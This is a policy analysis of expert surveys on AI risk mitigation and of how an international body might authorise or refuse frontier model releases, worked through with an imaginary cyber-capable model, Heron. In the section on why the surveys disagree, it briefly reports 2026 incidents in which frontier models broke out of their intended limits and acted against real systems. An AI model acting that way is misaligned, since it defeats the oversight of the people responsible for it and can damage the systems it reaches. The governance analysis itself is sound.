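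In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether 27 company measures would reduce risks in four areas: critical sectors such as infrastructure, democratic processes, mass-casualty weapons, and bias. Depending on the area, 70–91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. For measures taken before deployment, the figures were 70–86% for risk assessments and 62–87% for outside audits of models.

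This panel's approval of audits seems to contradict the RAND study, but its members assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that capable regulators would oversee it. At least 91% thought each measure technically feasible, though that doesn't mean a legislature would require it. Together, the two studies suggest that outside audits would help if they were compulsory and well run, and that in early 2025 experts doubted the United States would make them so. There is reason for some caution about the panel's results, since only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry and the lead author is at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

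### Testing, outside audits and disclosure

Experts rated testing before release, outside scrutiny and disclosure of problems highly in almost every study that asked about them. The main exception is the low rating RAND's panel gave mandatory audits, though the panel liked incentives to disclose. The agreement is probably real, but the surveys are not fully independent. Jonas Schuett led both the 2023 survey and the one on thresholds, Noemi Dreksler worked on the 2023 and 2024 surveys, and all three surveys drew on a fairly small community of AI governance specialists.

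These measures are also easy to agree on because most of them leave the final decision with the company. Support tends to weaken as an outside body gains power over that decision. In the 2024 survey, a majority in every risk area (51–78%) thought it would be effective for a third party to set limits that trigger an immediate halt to development or deployment, but this range is lower than for audits.

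Experts do not seem to object in principle to stopping a dangerous model. In 2023, pausing development when a company detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities ranked 16th of 50, well above notifying the government. Experts may be more divided over who gets to stop such a model, which is the central issue for any authorising body, whether American or international.

On the choice between American and international authority, these studies offer very little:

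| Study | What experts judged | Nearest thing to an international option |
|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues | Legal and policy measures in 11 categories | None among the five categories singled out as most or least promising |
| Schuett and colleagues (2025) | Statements about thresholds | Internationally harmonised thresholds, and advice from intergovernmental organisations |
| Saeri and colleagues | The size of 24 risks, and responsibility for them | "Governance actors", national or international |
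| Uuk and colleagues | The effectiveness of 27 company measures | None |
| Schuett and colleagues (2023) | Practices that companies should adopt | None |

The thresholds survey comes closest to addressing an international body. Its respondents ranked international harmonisation sixth among eight desirable qualities of a threshold, behind qualities such as being verifiable and enforceable. But countries can harmonise thresholds without a shared institution. The question about who should set thresholds did not include an international body among the choices. Intergovernmental organisations appeared only as a source of advice, ranking third of six, behind research institutions and civil society.

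The high ratings for testing and audits are no evidence that experts would choose them over an international body, because the list they rated did not include that option.

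## Why some expert groups rank international coordination last

In a 2026 survey, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, asked national security practitioners how well various approaches, including testing and safeguards, would reduce catastrophic AI risk. International coordination came last, with only 44% rating it highly. Yet 61% of the same panel wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons. The two results are compatible, since people can support pursuing an agreement without expecting it to be highly effective.

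### The survey of national security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior National Security Council officials, and 93% of respondents had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and two of the paper's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute.

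Respondents scored each approach from one (not effective) to five (highly effective). The report gives two sets of results for this question. Its policy summary lists testing and evaluation at 79%, technical safeguards at 74%, operational governance at 71% and international coordination at 44%. In Finding 33, the detailed account, the share of respondents who gave a four or five is 74% for testing and 69% for technical safeguards.

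The difference probably comes from how the researchers treated people who answered "unsure", though neither the methods chapter nor the appendices explain it. If 6.5% of respondents were unsure about testing and 74% of all respondents gave it a four or five, then 79% of those who gave a score did so (74 ÷ 93.5). The same calculation turns 69% into 74%. The researchers say they based percentages on valid answers to each question, and they may have counted "unsure" as valid in one place but not in the other. This explanation fits the numbers but is a guess, so it is safest to quote both sets.

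If the guess is right, the 44% also excludes respondents who were unsure, so the share of all respondents who rated international coordination highly was slightly lower. Including unsure respondents would lower the figure for operational governance more, from 71% to about 62%, because 12% were unsure about it, but international coordination would still rank last.

Some respondents outside the 44% gave international coordination a middling score, so the other 56% did not all think it useless. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found meaningful shares of respondents at all five points of the scale and no clear consensus. By contrast, large majorities gave monitoring and emergency preparedness one of the top two scores, and very few chose "not effective".

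The panel also did not think the danger was small. Twenty-six percent gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. The researchers also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI leadership. Of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit.

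### How precise the 44% is

The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage from a random sample is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people. With p = 0.44 and n = 111, that is about 9 percentage points. Even if the institute had picked its 111 respondents at random from all US national security practitioners, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 35% to 53%. The survey therefore could not rule out that a small majority of practitioners rate international coordination highly.

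The last-place ranking is more certain than the exact percentage. Operational governance scored 27 points higher. The margin of error for the difference between two answers from the same 111 people is at most about 16 points, so random sampling alone would be unlikely to produce a gap that large.

But this was not a random sample. The institute recruited people through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Of the 350 people it invited, 239 did not complete the survey, and the formula does not account for how their views might differ. If 60% of those 239 would have given international coordination a four or five, the share among everyone invited would be 55%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say the sample probably contains too many people who see AI as an important policy issue.

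Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which adds some uncertainty because this can favour options near the top of a list. Sixteen people also answered in an interview, where they may have felt pressure to give a respectable answer. The researchers doubt that the interviews changed the overall results much, which seems right given how few there were.

### Support for arms control in the same panel

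Only 10% of respondents opposed arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons, and 17% were uncertain. Most of the 14 people who chose "other" gave qualified support. Some doubted that governments could design or enforce such agreements, while others wanted non-binding norms first.

Since 61% of respondents supported arms control and 44% rated international coordination highly, at least roughly one in six must have supported arms control without rating coordination highly. This is reasonable, because a former official might think an agreement has a one-in-five chance of succeeding and still want the government to pursue it if the downsides of negotiating are small compared with those of an arms race.

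The panel also saw a need for international rules. Its greatest diplomatic concern was the lack of international norms for military AI, which more than a third of respondents called extremely concerning. Most respondents (54%) expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7% expected AI to reduce it.

The researchers asked the 42 people who answered an optional section on nuclear weapons how arms control should deal with AI in nuclear systems. Confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about how each country uses AI in nuclear command, were chosen by 72%, while 62% supported prohibitions on specific uses and 59% supported using AI to help verify treaties. Only 26% favoured relying on informal norms alone, and 5% wanted to keep AI out of arms control altogether.

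These answers show considerable support for international limits concerning weapons, but Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, is a commercial product. A retired general could want a treaty that keeps AI away from nuclear launch decisions and still object to Chinese officials having a say over whether an American company may sell Heron. The 61% is therefore weak evidence of support for an international authorising body.

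### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed a different group at almost the same time. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. The council recruited respondents from its own members and from a network of foreign policy institutes around the world. Of those who gave their location, 84% were in North America, and of those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older.

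Respondents predicted how coherent international AI governance would be in 2035, on a scale up to 100. The low end meant that each major country runs its own competing framework, and 100 meant that all major countries follow common rules with enforcement mechanisms. The median answer was 29. More than 80% of answers were below 50, and 52% were below 30.

The Council on Foreign Relations summarises this as more than 80% expecting fragmented governance, which is fair if "fragmented" means closer to separate frameworks than to common ones. But someone who answered 40 might expect a good deal of cooperation, such as shared testing methods or a US-China agreement on a few dangerous uses, without expecting every major country to obey the same enforceable rules.

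Respondents were at least as pessimistic about national institutions. Only 5% expected domestic bodies such as regulators and courts to keep pace with AI. The question covered institutions in different countries rather than the United States specifically. Still, low expectations for international governance are not a reason to rely on national rules if the same experts also expect national institutions to fall behind.

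In CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order*, a plurality of respondents named a US-China agreement as the likeliest route to binding multilateral rules. This doesn't show that they expect such rules, because respondents were asked which actor or coalition would most likely have driven a binding framework if one emerges by 2035. The choices included the European Union, a United Nations process and a coalition of countries from the Global South. An expert who gives any such framework a 5% chance can still think that the United States and China would have to start it. The questionnaire has a separate question on how likely a binding treaty with verification is, and CFR itself calls a US-China agreement "a dim prospect".

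The council's summary is less careful about accidents. It reports that more than 70% of respondents see a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. The questionnaire listed seven events and asked respondents how much each would shift their forecasts if it happened within three years. More than 70% thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent, but that figure doesn't measure how likely they thought an accident was. Fifty-three percent thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment governance further.

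All of these answers about governance are forecasts. The council did not ask whether the United States should join an international body, or how much risk such a body would remove. Its survey is good evidence that foreign policy experts doubt common rules are feasible, but it tells us almost nothing about whether they want them.

### Why the surveys disagree

More than half of the AI experts in the 2023 survey preferred international management of AI, but the national security panel ranked international coordination last. Several differences between the surveys might explain this, some more convincingly than others.

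The survey's funder probably does not explain the low rating. The Future of Life Institute favours limits on advanced AI, and its AI and national security lead, Hamza Chaudhry, called for detailed talks with China at the survey's launch event, according to Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. A funder with those views would have little reason to want international coordination ranked last, though its involvement could still have affected which questions the researchers asked or who agreed to take part. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the council's project, but it is not obvious how this would have made the forecasts more pessimistic.

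Timing does not explain much either. The two 2026 surveys overlapped, and no outside event can explain why one panel gave such different answers about coordination and arms control in the same questionnaire. But the results may no longer be current. In July and August 2026, after both surveys had closed, several incidents became public in which frontier models broke out of their intended limits and acted against real systems. The Institute for Security and Technology quotes Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, as sure that these incidents would have influenced the results.

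The incidents might have made practitioners more supportive of international rules, as the council's respondents would predict, or convinced them that the urgent need was better testing at home. In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments on a slowdown, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. In the same month, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) described the US and China as each seeing the other as the problem. Within a few weeks, a practitioner could have become more hopeful about restraint but less hopeful about cooperation with China.

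Profession probably matters more. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The national security panel was more evenly divided when the institute asked about speed and safety, with 32% leaning towards safety, 29% towards speed and 38% wanting a balance. This comparison is only suggestive, because the questions differ and the summer's incidents fell between the two surveys.

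In written answers, most respondents on the national security panel saw the main opportunity in preventing conflict, including through international norms and red lines, while a vocal minority thought the real advantage lay in American primacy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that this split followed respondents' professional backgrounds, so a panel with more diplomats might have rated international coordination differently. Only 28% of respondents listed diplomacy as an area of expertise, compared with 55% for technology or technology policy.

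The surveys cannot properly test the effect of nationality. Everyone on the national security panel was based in the United States, as were many of the council's respondents, and neither survey covers the views of Chinese officials. The closest evidence is from the general public. Lundgren and Tallberg estimated support for complete packages of rules and found that the most popular one combined safety, government authority and international collaboration. Support for it was fairly similar in China, Europe and the United States, although Chinese respondents most strongly favoured government authority at the national level. Being American does not by itself seem to make people hostile to international rules, but this evidence covers citizens' preferences rather than officials' judgements about what would work.

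A better explanation is that the word "coordination" is as vague as "international management" was in the 2023 survey. It could mean anything from an annual summit to a body that can refuse to authorise a model. Someone who thinks summits achieve nothing might give coordination a two and a body with legal power a four. The nuclear answers show that the form of an arrangement can matter a lot, since support ranged from 26% for informal norms alone to 72% for confidence-building measures. They do not show that people always prefer stronger arrangements, because the most popular measure, sharing information, is fairly weak.

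The list also mixes methods with the people who would use them. If an international body tested Heron, found that its safeguards failed and refused to authorise its release, that would be both testing and international coordination. A respondent who gave testing a five might have imagined an American agency, a company's own staff or an international team, because testing is useful whoever does it. The high score for testing therefore does not mean that the panel prefers a US-only policy to an international one.

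The other plausible explanation is that respondents mixed effectiveness with feasibility. Two former officials might both believe that a US-China agreement would greatly reduce the risk, but that China will almost certainly refuse to sign. One might assume that the agreement exists and give coordination a five, while the other considers what coordination is likely to achieve in practice and gives it a two. If many respondents differed in this way, their answers would be spread widely across the scale, as they were. Real disagreement about whether agreements work would produce the same pattern, so the spread alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

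Other researchers have measured such judgments separately, as Romanosky and colleagues did with desirability and feasibility. Uuk and colleagues asked experts about technical feasibility separately from effectiveness. They found that 98% thought outside audits of models were technically feasible, while fewer thought audits were effective against any single type of risk.

One result from the national security survey counts against the feasibility explanation. The panel gave testing its highest score, even though respondents complained in their written answers that the US government cannot independently test and verify AI systems. They seem to have scored testing on what it would achieve if done properly. They may have treated coordination differently because the US can hire more testers on its own but cannot make China cooperate. If so, the 44% understates how effective the panel would consider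 coordination if both countries joined and complied. We don't know by how much, because nobody asked the panel to assume this.

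## How an international body would authorise a model

Survey respondents who rated "international coordination" had to imagine the arrangement for themselves. An international body that could refuse a release would have to settle which models it examines, who tests them and how its members vote, among other details. No such body exists, but published proposals describe most of the steps it would need. Each step could go wrong for a model like Heron, the imaginary American model that can write working attacks on business software.

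### What brings a model under the rule

The usual trigger for authorisation is the amount of computation used in training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposed treaties and found that they generally set lower thresholds than national laws. The thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, compared with 10²⁶ in the House bill. Heron used 3 × 10²⁶, which exceeds all of them. But the lowest threshold would also cover models trained with 1/300,000 of Heron's computation, and the testers would spend most of their time on harmless systems.

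Thresholds also go out of date. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the computing cost of a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If the number of operations fell that fast, a company could match Heron two years later with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and stay below a threshold of 10²⁶. Some researchers therefore want thresholds reviewed every year, and others every couple of months. In an international body, members would have to negotiate each review, and a member whose companies benefit from an outdated threshold would have a reason to stall.

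Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model at least partly exists, so it makes sense for the body to use computation to decide which models to examine and test results to decide which to refuse. The body would also have to define which computation counts. If it counted only the main training run, Heron's developer could make that run smaller and do more of the work afterwards.

If a company only has to apply before releasing a model, Heron could already be writing code for its successor while the application is pending. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge suggests testing models both during and after training. Scholefield and colleagues also want tests during development, at intervals that public safety institutes approve. Testing during training would reveal the problem sooner, but the body would still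 need a rule on internal use, such as letting only the company's safety testers use Heron until the first results are in.

### What the developer submits

The main document would be a safety case, in which Heron's developer would have to identify the hazards, describe how each could lead to harm and show that the safeguards keep the risk below a set limit. Other industries have such limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year. Nobody can reliably calculate a similar figure for Heron. The UK's AI safety institute said in 2024 that tests could not yet certify a system as safe.

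When evidence about a model's risks is uncertain, the decision to authorise it depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe two views. Luca Righetti assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous, so he wants tests that would convince policymakers and the public. He points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless. For example, a model can answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers produce positive evidence of safety, as many high-risk industries do, though they accept that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions.

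Putting the burden of proof on the developer would make obstruction easy in a body with two rival members. A Chinese delegate who wanted to delay Heron could do so by remaining unconvinced, without finding anything wrong with it.

The submission would also be dangerous if stolen. Criminals could use its record of how the company's testers got round Heron's safeguards, and a rival laboratory could use its account of how the company trained and protected the model. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, the level likely to stop organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees. An international office with files on every frontier model would be an even more attractive target than a single company.

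The US regulator could keep the full file and send the international body only its conclusions. This would protect the company's secrets, but China would have to take the regulator's word for what the file contains.

### Who tests the model, and where

Testers with "black-box" access to a model send it requests and read the answers, as a customer would. Testers with "white-box" access can also examine its weights and retrain it. Black-box tests can show whether a patient user can get a working attack out of Heron, but not how easily someone could remove its safeguards by retraining it. That matters because the developer plans to publish the weights a year after launch. The body could therefore accept black-box tests for a licence to sell access, and require white-box tests before anyone can download the model.

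It is hard to imagine foreign officials doing white-box testing, because a tester who can copy the weights can steal the product. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) warn that states may try to use a monitoring organisation to obtain leading laboratories' technology. Scholefield and colleagues expect that national institutes will often be able to do the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so they would need to recognise each other's results. Under such an arrangement, an American institute would test Heron on the developer's premises, and its Chinese counterpart would accept the findings.

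This arrangement protects secrets, but it leaves each country to judge its own companies' models. The two institutes could partly fix this by agreeing on the tests in advance and having Chinese testers repeat some of them with black-box access. If the Chinese testers got Heron to produce working attacks far more often than the Americans reported, the body would have grounds to investigate.

Testers may also lack the authority to bind their governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither the United States nor China yet has institutions that combine the technical capacity to evaluate models with authority over national security. Testers from both countries could agree that Heron is too dangerous to release and still be unable to commit either government to stopping it.

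### How the members would decide

Suppose the testers agree that Heron can write working attacks but disagree about how well its safeguards work. The outcome then depends on the voting rule and on what happens if the members cannot agree. Requiring unanimity between the United States and China can have opposite effects, depending on what the rule covers. If both must agree to approve Heron, either can keep it off the market, but if both must agree to refuse it, either can let it through.

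An invented example shows how much the approval rule matters. Suppose each country would wrongly approve 20% of dangerous models and wrongly refuse 10% of safe ones, and the two countries' mistakes are independent. If either country can refuse a model, a dangerous one gets through only when both make a mistake, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Both countries approve a safe model 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the body blocks 19% of safe models. The table applies the same error rates to a neutral third member and to individual experts on a panel.

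| Decision rule | Dangerous models approved | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either country can refuse | 4% | 19% |
| Both countries must agree to refuse | 36% | 1% |
| Majority of three members | 10% | 3% |
| Majority of a five-person technical panel | 6% | 1% |

The panel does well here because five independent judges rarely make the same mistake. But real panellists would probably read the same test reports. If they all relied on one flawed test, they would make the same mistakes, and the panel would do no better than a single judge, approving 20% of dangerous models and blocking 10% of safe ones.

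The best rule depends on how much worse it is to approve a dangerous model than to block a safe one. Suppose 100 models apply and five are dangerous. If either country can refuse a model, the body will on average approve 0.2 dangerous models and block about 18 safe ones. If both must agree to refuse, it will on average approve 1.8 dangerous models and block about one safe model. Letting either country refuse is therefore the better rule only if approving a dangerous model does more than about 11 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That is easy to believe if a dangerous model could cause mass death, but less so if it could cause a wave of ordinary fraud.

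A company can resubmit a model that the body wrongly refused, and can withdraw a wrongly approved one if customers reach it only through an interface, but nobody can recall published weights. So there is a good case for letting either country refuse the release of weights, while a majority or a panel decides on interface access.

Governments would also have motives beyond safety. If China refused 30% of safe American models to give its own companies time to catch up, a rule that lets either country refuse would block 37% of them instead of 19%. Favouritism would do more damage under a rule that requires both countries to refuse. If the United States wrongly approved half of all dangerous American models, 60% would be authorised under that rule, but only 10% if either country could refuse alone. The two governments could also trade votes, each approving the other's doubtful model, and no voting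 rule in the table would prevent this.

In a body with two members, a majority vote would require both to agree, so majority voting only works with more members. Existing security bodies differ widely in membership. The commission that oversees the START nuclear treaties consists of US and Russian officials who decide by consensus, whereas the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons elect a 41-member executive council (Wasil et al., 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). A large council could outvote the United States on an American model, or China on a Chinese one.

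OpenAI has said it would support a US-led global body with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Leadership could mean anything from chairing meetings to having a casting vote. If the two countries were the only members, a casting vote would give the United States the final say on every model, including Chinese ones.

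Some proposals separate technical judgements from political ones. Cass-Beggs and colleagues' *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests a council for political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor their implementation, and a way to settle disputes. In Heron's case, the commission would estimate how often its safeguards fail, and the council would decide whether that rate is acceptable. Governments could still refuse a model for selfish reasons, but this would be more obvious if they went against the commission's advice.

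The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a similar division. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the United States and China would initially make up an Executive Council that acts by unanimous consensus and whose members can veto a technical body's decisions. That body's director-general could change important thresholds in an emergency, but the council would have to approve the change after 30 days. This is a sensible way to keep slow negotiations from delaying an urgent response.

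However, the council also approves challenge inspections, which investigate suspected cheating. If approval must be unanimous, a country could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The draft does support each country separately checking on the other, which would make such a veto less useful.

The body could also limit the grounds for refusing a model. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes Dario Amodei's proposal for a national law, which covers unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under a similar international list, a Chinese delegate could object that Heron is skilled at writing cyberattacks, but not openly that Heron would take customers from a Chinese company.

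### What happens after the decision

A refusal would not have to be final. Belfield suggests that regulators could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training on different data. Heron's developer might return three months later with safeguards that withstand a patient attacker, and the body would then test the new version.

The body would need help from national law to stop a company that ignored the refusal. An article in War on the Rocks about US oversight argues that creating an evaluator and creating the authority to act on its findings are separate problems. It recommends that Congress require written determinations, strict time limits and judicial review for emergency restrictions. Judicial review would be difficult if the main evidence against Heron came from a foreign government that refused to show it to an American court.

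A refusal that covered only release would leave Heron running inside the company, where someone could still steal it. The order would need to specify whether employees may keep using Heron, for what purposes and under what security. Stopping all internal use would also stop the research needed to fix the safeguards, so a narrow exception for safety work would make sense.

The body might also approve Heron and later discover a serious flaw. If the developer still controlled access, the body could order it to withdraw the model. US action against two Anthropic models in June 2026 made them unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The withdrawal was quick, but it affected harmless users too. An international body could limit the disruption by ordering the developer to switch off only a particular ability,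 if the developer can do that reliably.

The approval would apply to a specific version of the model, set of safeguards and form of access. Publishing the weights later, or connecting Heron to tools that let it run the attacks it writes, should require a new application.

Routine updates are harder to handle. If the developer improves Heron every week and each review takes two months, eight or nine updates will arrive before the body finishes reviewing the first. If updates need no review, a series of small changes could turn Heron into a model that nobody has tested. The body could let the developer make minor changes freely but require it to repeat the main tests at fixed intervals and submit a new application if the results get worse by more than an agreed amount. Urgent repairs to safeguards should take effect immediately and be reviewed afterwards.

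### Who can refuse a release in the published designs

Few of the best-known designs would give an international body the power to refuse an individual release. Ho and colleagues describe four kinds of institution:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance.
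- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced systems and widen access to them.
- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to work on safety.

The Governance Organization comes closest to a release authority. Ho and colleagues list issuing certifications and licences among the ways it could monitor compliance, but they leave open whether it should monitor compliance at all. They also warn that international standard-setting tends to be slow and that AI may change faster than the standards.

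Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation certify countries rather than companies or models. A US regulator would decide whether to license Heron, and the international organisation would check whether the US system met minimum standards. Members could ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and stop selling advanced chips to them. They could also make these bans a condition of certification, so a country that failed to enforce them would risk losing its own certificate.

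The threat of losing certification is a strong incentive for a country that needs foreign markets and chips, but it is a clumsy way to stop one model. If the US regulator wrongly approved Heron, the organisation could threaten to withdraw certification from the whole United States. Other members would be reluctant to carry out the threat because they would lose access to American AI.

Certification also relies on each national regulator being independent enough to reject models from its own country's companies. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses cases from China's regulation of technology, finance and energy to question a treaty proposal that depends on independent regulators. The same worry applies to the United States if a president can pressure a regulator to approve a favoured company's model.

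Belfield also leaves the decision on release with national regulators, so neither his international agency nor the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose could block Heron's release. His agency would set common standards, monitor whether countries and companies followed them and perhaps inspect data centres. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. The agency would examine companies and data centres more directly than Trager and colleagues' organisation would, though Belfield describes the difference as one of degree.

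Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty that goes further. A network of public safety institutes would examine models above a compute threshold, and member states would have to pause development of any model the institutes found to pose an unacceptable risk. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues say it would need both the United States and China to be effective. This is the closest of these designs to an international release authority, because a pause in development would also keep Heron off the market. But national governments would enforce the pause, and Scholefield and colleagues do not specify how many institutes must agree on one.

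MIRI's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Heron's training used 300 times the upper limit. Some models that already existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, are also estimated to have exceeded that limit, but under the draft people could keep using existing AI systems.

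Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would have large downsides, including lost benefits from AI, the loss of the US lead, possible leaks of sensitive information and some added risk of authoritarian abuse. They think the danger of racing towards superintelligence is worse. Their agreement would make a separate release authority less important, because it would prevent the most capable new models from being built. Supporting the agreement is therefore not the same as supporting a body that would examine models like Heron and approve the safe ones.

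In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in the law and policy journal Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that constraints on the development and deployment of frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. If so, an authorising body could attach conditions to Heron's licence and learn whether the company kept them. However, an auditor who finds a violation still needs someone with the power to stop the release.

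| Design | What the international institution decides | Who could refuse Heron's release |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' Governance Organization | Standards, and possibly compliance or licences | National regulators, unless it gains licensing power |
| Trager and colleagues | Whether a country's regulation is good enough | The US regulator |
| Belfield | Common standards and whether members follow them | The US regulator |
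| Scholefield and colleagues | Whether a model's risk is unacceptable | The network of institutes, through a pause that states enforce |
| Scher and colleagues | Which training runs may go ahead | Nobody, because the training ban applies first |

### Whether nuclear precedents fit

Many of these designs borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safeguards and inspects nuclear sites. Belfield responds to three criticisms of the comparison.

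One objection is that governments agreed on the nuclear danger when they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 but do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that the leading governments already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will produce evidence on the points still in dispute. Later events partly support him. GCSP calls testing before deployment the strongest point of agreement between the United States and China, and reports that a framework from Shanghai AI Lab requires tests for extreme risks before release. But it also notes that the US executive order of June 2026 rejects mandatory licensing, so governments may agree that a model such as Heron needs testing without agreeing that anyone may refuse to authorise it.

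Another criticism is that AI is software, while inspectors can see and measure nuclear material. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes huge amounts of equipment and electricity. He expects the largest training runs by 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's and need five gigawatts of power. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear good has six to 59 manufacturers.

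This reply is good for a body that controls training but weaker for a body that controls release, because Heron, once trained, is a file. A nuclear inspector can count fuel rods and notice that one is missing, but a thief who copies Heron's weights leaves the original in place. Belfield also acknowledges that his case would weaken if developers found ways to train frontier models with much less computation or across many scattered sites.

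The last criticism is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield says that, according to most assessments, it has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations, and that 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to it. Wasil and colleagues describe a more mixed record for nuclear agreements. Iran's illegal programme came to light in 2002, which led to sanctions and then a deal in 2015. The United States later withdrew from that deal. Russia stopped allowing inspections under the START treaties in 2023. Nuclear agreements can evidently last for many years, but they depend on powerful members choosing to stay.

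These replies do not address two further problems with using the IAEA as a model. National regulators license nuclear power stations, so the IAEA is not a precedent for an international licence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires inspections mainly of countries without nuclear weapons and lets the United States and China keep theirs, whereas an AI authorising body would have to restrain these two leading powers. The START treaties are a better precedent for that because they limited the two largest nuclear arsenals and gave both sides an equal say. Civil aviation is another useful comparison. Ho and colleagues point out that countries can keep out flights from places that lack international certification, which gives airlines' home countries a reason to meet the standards.

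Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager raise a broader objection in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They suggest reconsidering an international monopoly, an idea that many scholars and policymakers favoured early in the nuclear era. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring but could weaken national sovereignty.

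*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the annotated version of MIRI's draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, cites the international ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology early. The precedent is real, but it does not contradict the objection, because armies had many other weapons and gave up little by accepting the ban.

The objection is much stronger against a ban on training than against controls on commercial release. If an authorising body refused to let Heron's developer sell it, the US government could still use Heron for defence, unless the agreement also covered military and internal use. Major powers would therefore accept a release authority more readily, but it would not address the risks from models that governments keep for themselves.

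## What the United States can do alone

The United States can act alone to control the chips that developers need to train frontier models, and it can act on a model before or after its release. The federal government did all three in 2026. These measures did not need China's agreement, but none gave a US agency a standing power to refuse a release.

| Measure | Legal basis | Whom it covers | What it can stop | What escapes it |
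|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | The president's authority over federal agencies | Developers that volunteer | Nothing without the developer's consent | Any developer that declines |
| Access directive of 12 June | Export control law | Foreign users of two Anthropic models | Use of a model that its developer still hosts | Published weights and foreign models |
| Chip rule of 19 November | Export control law | Suppliers and users of advanced chips, in any country | Large-scale use of those chips for Chinese companies | Chips outside US control |

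### The June executive order

The executive order is weaker than the version the White House first prepared. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, President Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days of government access, whereas officials had earlier considered a 90-day review.

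The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. This limited release may come well before the public launch.

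The White House order defines covered models only by their cyber capabilities. It would probably cover Heron, the imaginary American model that can write working attacks on business software, but not a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

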